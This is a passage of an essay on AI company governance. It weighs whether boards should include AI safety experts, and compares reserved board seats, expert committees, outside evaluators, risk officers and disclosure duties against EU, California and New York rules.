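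A board could reduce this problem by pairing a specialist in testing AI models with a safety engineer from a field such as nuclear power, who would have no loyalty to any theory of how AI will develop. Some AI specialists are also willing to criticise their own company, as Helen Toner did when she was on OpenAI's board. But no rule can require independent judgment, so the people who choose the directors have to look for it.

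Companies might also define "expert" loosely. Boeing's settlement let it count an industry executive as an expert, and an AI developer could nominate someone who had run a software business. A stricter rule could require recent work, such as having designed, run or audited tests for dangerous abilities in advanced models within the past three years. The time limit matters because experts in fast-moving fields may need to keep working in them to stay current, as the Society for Corporate Governance (2026) noted in its discussion of the Debevoise memo. But each condition that makes the definition more meaningful also worsens the shortage of candidates.

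### Whether someone else could supply the knowledge

Directors can get expert advice without being experts themselves, and Gesser and colleagues suggest that most boards could learn enough from advisers and regular briefings. In October 2026 Anthropic agreed to let METR assess its models and safety practices. METR has full-time staff who can run experiments, while an expert director might spend a few days a month reading reports. METR would probably answer most technical questions better than an expert director would.

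This is a good reason to think that outside evaluators matter more than a reserved board seat. But they do not make expert directors unnecessary, because an evaluator usually cannot force a company to act. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, criticises Amodei for comparing METR's role at Anthropic to that of bank supervisors, who are effective only because the government can impose serious penalties. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) found a similar weakness in a proposal for mandatory testing by CAISI, the US government's centre for evaluating AI models. CAISI could not block a release, and a developer could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline.

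Someone with authority therefore has to act on what evaluators find. Suppose METR tells Anthropic's board that an important test is unreliable, and the company's staff reply with 40 pages explaining why the test is good enough. The directors could hire a third group, but its report might also be disputed. Eventually they have to follow the argument themselves or decide whom to trust. An expert director would need to recognise a weak reply, but could leave finding the original flaw to METR. Model evaluation is also a young profession. News From The States' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) reports that California and dozens of countries want mandatory AI audits while lawmakers are still learning what evaluators do.

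A different objection applies to Anthropic's trustees, who mainly choose directors and so may need to judge people more than AI models. An alignment researcher might choose brilliant scientists who have never had to stand up to a chief executive. OpenAI's directors failed in 2023 more because they were inexperienced in running a board than because they knew too little about AI.

This objection is mostly right, but trustees still need some technical knowledge to vote on risk reports that rely on comparisons with rivals and to approve outside reviewers. They also need to recognise a good safety expert if they want to appoint one to the board, and people who know little about a field can struggle to tell experts from people who only sound confident. One specialist among the five trustees would probably be enough. The case for requiring safety expertise is therefore stronger for the board's safety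 committee than for the trust.

Anthropic's recent conduct might also suggest that a company with careful managers doesn't need expert directors. The company delayed pre-training, the first and usually the largest stage of training, for its next model from November 2026 until at least January. The Straits Times reports that the delay let it move staff to security work and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Amodei said no safety incident had prompted the delay. The board had no independent safety expert at the time, but Amodei is both a director and a safety researcher.

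The delay is good evidence that a knowledgeable chief executive can make cautious decisions without an expert's oversight. But a requirement would matter most at a company whose managers were less careful, or when careful managers were wrong. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading US developers are rarely more than a few months apart, and a chief executive who feels that pressure may not always choose to wait.

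### Five ways to add expertise

A board seat reserved for a safety expert is only one possible design. The alternatives differ in how much information the expert can see and how much power the expert has to act on it.

| Design | Closest existing example | Main strength | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| A reserved board seat | Boeing's 2021 settlement | The expert sees what other directors see and has a vote | The others can outvote the expert |
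| An expert committee | OpenAI's SSC | Specialists can stop a release if they have the committee's votes | It relies on management for evidence unless it has its own staff |
| Independent advisers with a budget | Outside reviews requested by Anthropic's trust | Full-time specialists can repeat the company's tests | Directors can ignore their advice |
| A risk officer who reports to the board | Chief risk officers at large US banks | The officer sees daily work and accidents, not just releases | The chief executive may control the officer's pay and career |
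| A duty to disclose directors' expertise | Section 407 of the Sarbanes–Oxley Act | It is cheap and lets outsiders see gaps | A company can admit that it has no expert and carry on |

Sharma proposes a practical test for an AI company's promise to put safety first. The board needs authority to pause a release, money to sustain the pause, and consequences for anyone who bypasses the rules. The test does not require expertise, but it helps show what an expert would need to be useful.

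Sharma recommends that companies specify who can impose a pause, what evidence triggers it and what must change before work resumes. Anyone who overrides a pause should have to record their reasons before the release, so that the chief executive cannot release first and explain later. Of the five designs, only an expert committee can have the authority to impose a pause on its own. Three of the five members of OpenAI's committee specialise in AI safety or cybersecurity, so they could halt a release without the other two. One expert on Anthropic's seven-seat board would have to persuade at least three other directors.

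Expertise costs very little compared with a delay. If Anthropic's safety committee hired 20 testers at $1 million a year each, it would spend less than 0.02% of the roughly $117 billion the company expected to keep from its share sale. The testers would also need computing power, which could cost more than their salaries, but the company could afford even several times that amount. An expert who can commission tests is in a much better position than one who can only read management's results.

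A manager who breaks the rules faces consequences only if somebody finds out, and part-time directors are poorly placed to do so. OpenAI's board, for example, learned only later that Microsoft had tested GPT-4 in India without the safety panel's approval. A risk officer who works at the company every day would be more likely to find out quickly. Sharma would then require a prompt report to the responsible board committee, a plan to correct the problem and clear penalties for unauthorised overrides. But the officer will be reluctant to report a chief executive who can dismiss them.

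The designs therefore work better together than alone. A committee with authority, a risk officer who brings it problems, and a budget to check management's claims would together cover most of Sharma's test. A reserved seat alone would cover none of it. It would also be the easiest design to satisfy by appointing someone well known, which makes it a poor choice for a legal requirement.

A duty to disclose safety expertise is weaker than a duty to appoint experts, but legislators could introduce it soonest because it does not force companies to compete for scarce candidates. Anthropic's share-sale filing lists AI safety as one of the fields its trust is meant to cover. A disclosure rule would make the company identify the trustee with that expertise or explain why there was none. If there was none, investors, employees and journalists could press the company to find one.

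### What experts have endorsed

In the best-known survey on these designs, from 2023, Schuett and colleagues asked 92 specialists in AI safety and governance how much they agreed with 50 statements about what leading AI developers should do. Of those, 51 specialists replied. The survey did not ask whether boards should include safety experts, but several statements covered related designs.

About 86% agreed that developers should have an internal audit team that reports directly to the board, 81% that they should have a board risk committee, and 79% that they should have a chief risk officer. Agreement averaged 85% across all 50 statements, so these figures are not unusually high, and 98% wanted outside groups to audit models. The researchers suspect that the statements' abstract wording helped raise agreement.

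About one in ten respondents answered "I don't know" on the risk committee and the risk officer, but none did on outside audits of models. That may mean AI specialists knew little about company boards in 2023, much as directors knew little about AI. The specialists may also have doubted that committees would achieve much. Schuett and colleagues did not ask respondents why they answered as they did. They also chose whom to invite, and about half of those who replied worked for AI developers.

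The survey ended by asking what was missing from the list. One respondent suggested that developers should have an independent board with "technical AI safety expertise" and a mandate to put society's interests above profit. Nobody else raised this, so the survey is very weak evidence of support for expert directors. It isn't evidence of opposition either, since respondents spent a median of 11 minutes on the whole questionnaire. No later survey seems to have asked directly about expert directors.

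AI companies have since adopted some of what the experts endorsed. The researchers found no public sign in 2023 that any leading developer had a board risk committee, but OpenAI and Anthropic now each have one for safety. Companies have been slower to appoint risk officers. When Stelling and colleagues scored 12 companies' safety frameworks in 2025, the median score for having an executive in charge of risk was zero.

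### What laws and proposals ask of boards

The European Union's rules have the most detail on boards. Its AI Act covers developers of general-purpose models, and a code of practice describes one way to comply. Under the safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), a company should assign oversight of severe risks, preferably to a committee of the board or another suitable independent body. It should also have a senior executive who monitors those risks and does not run research or product development. Jared Kaplan was both Anthropic's chief science officer and its Responsible Scaling Officer, which would not fit this arrangement well.

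The Code does not require anyone on the committee to be a safety expert, but companies are expected to give the people responsible for risk enough staff, money, information and computing power, which could support a budget for independent advisers. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that the Code is voluntary. Meta declined to sign it in 2025. The law behind the Code is binding, however, and according to the *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the European Commission could start enforcing that law against developers of these models in August 2026.

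California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, relies on the companies' own technical knowledge. According to *Trust but Verify*, the law leaves developers to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, while giving government bodies the power to check what they disclose. Large developers must publish a safety framework that covers their internal governance, but SB 53 sets no qualifications for directors. It does require large developers to let employees report safety concerns anonymously, and to share those reports and the company's responses with directors at least once a quarter. Boeing's board had no similar reporting channel before the 737 MAX crashes.

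SB 53 also requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish. The fine for a violation is at most $1 million, which is trivial for companies of this size. The rule may have more effect through directors' duty of oversight, because directors who ignored breaches of the framework would find it harder to argue that they had only taken a business risk. This gives them a reason to check whether staff follow the framework, but not whether the framework is any good.

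New York's RAISE Act takes a similar approach and does not require expert directors either. Anthropic wants the federal government to go further than both states. Its *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes that developers publish regular risk reports and hire at least one qualified independent evaluator.

Amodei's November 2026 proposal for federal legislation has five parts: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators based inside companies, limits on using AI to build better AI, and rules to slow the most advanced development. None concerns who sits on a company's board. Parekh (2026) explains in *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027* that government agencies or licensed testers would examine models, and that the government could block an internal training run as well as a release. That would address much of Karpf's criticism of evaluators not backed by penalties.

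Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) compared proposals by the leaders of three AI developers, including Amodei, and found that all three wanted outside organisations to set standards, certify compliance and limit access to models they considered too dangerous. If Congress created a strong regulator of this kind, developers would have less need for experts on their boards. But the regulator would have to hire many of the same people, and until it existed, boards would be among the few bodies able to overrule a chief executive who wanted to release a dangerous model.
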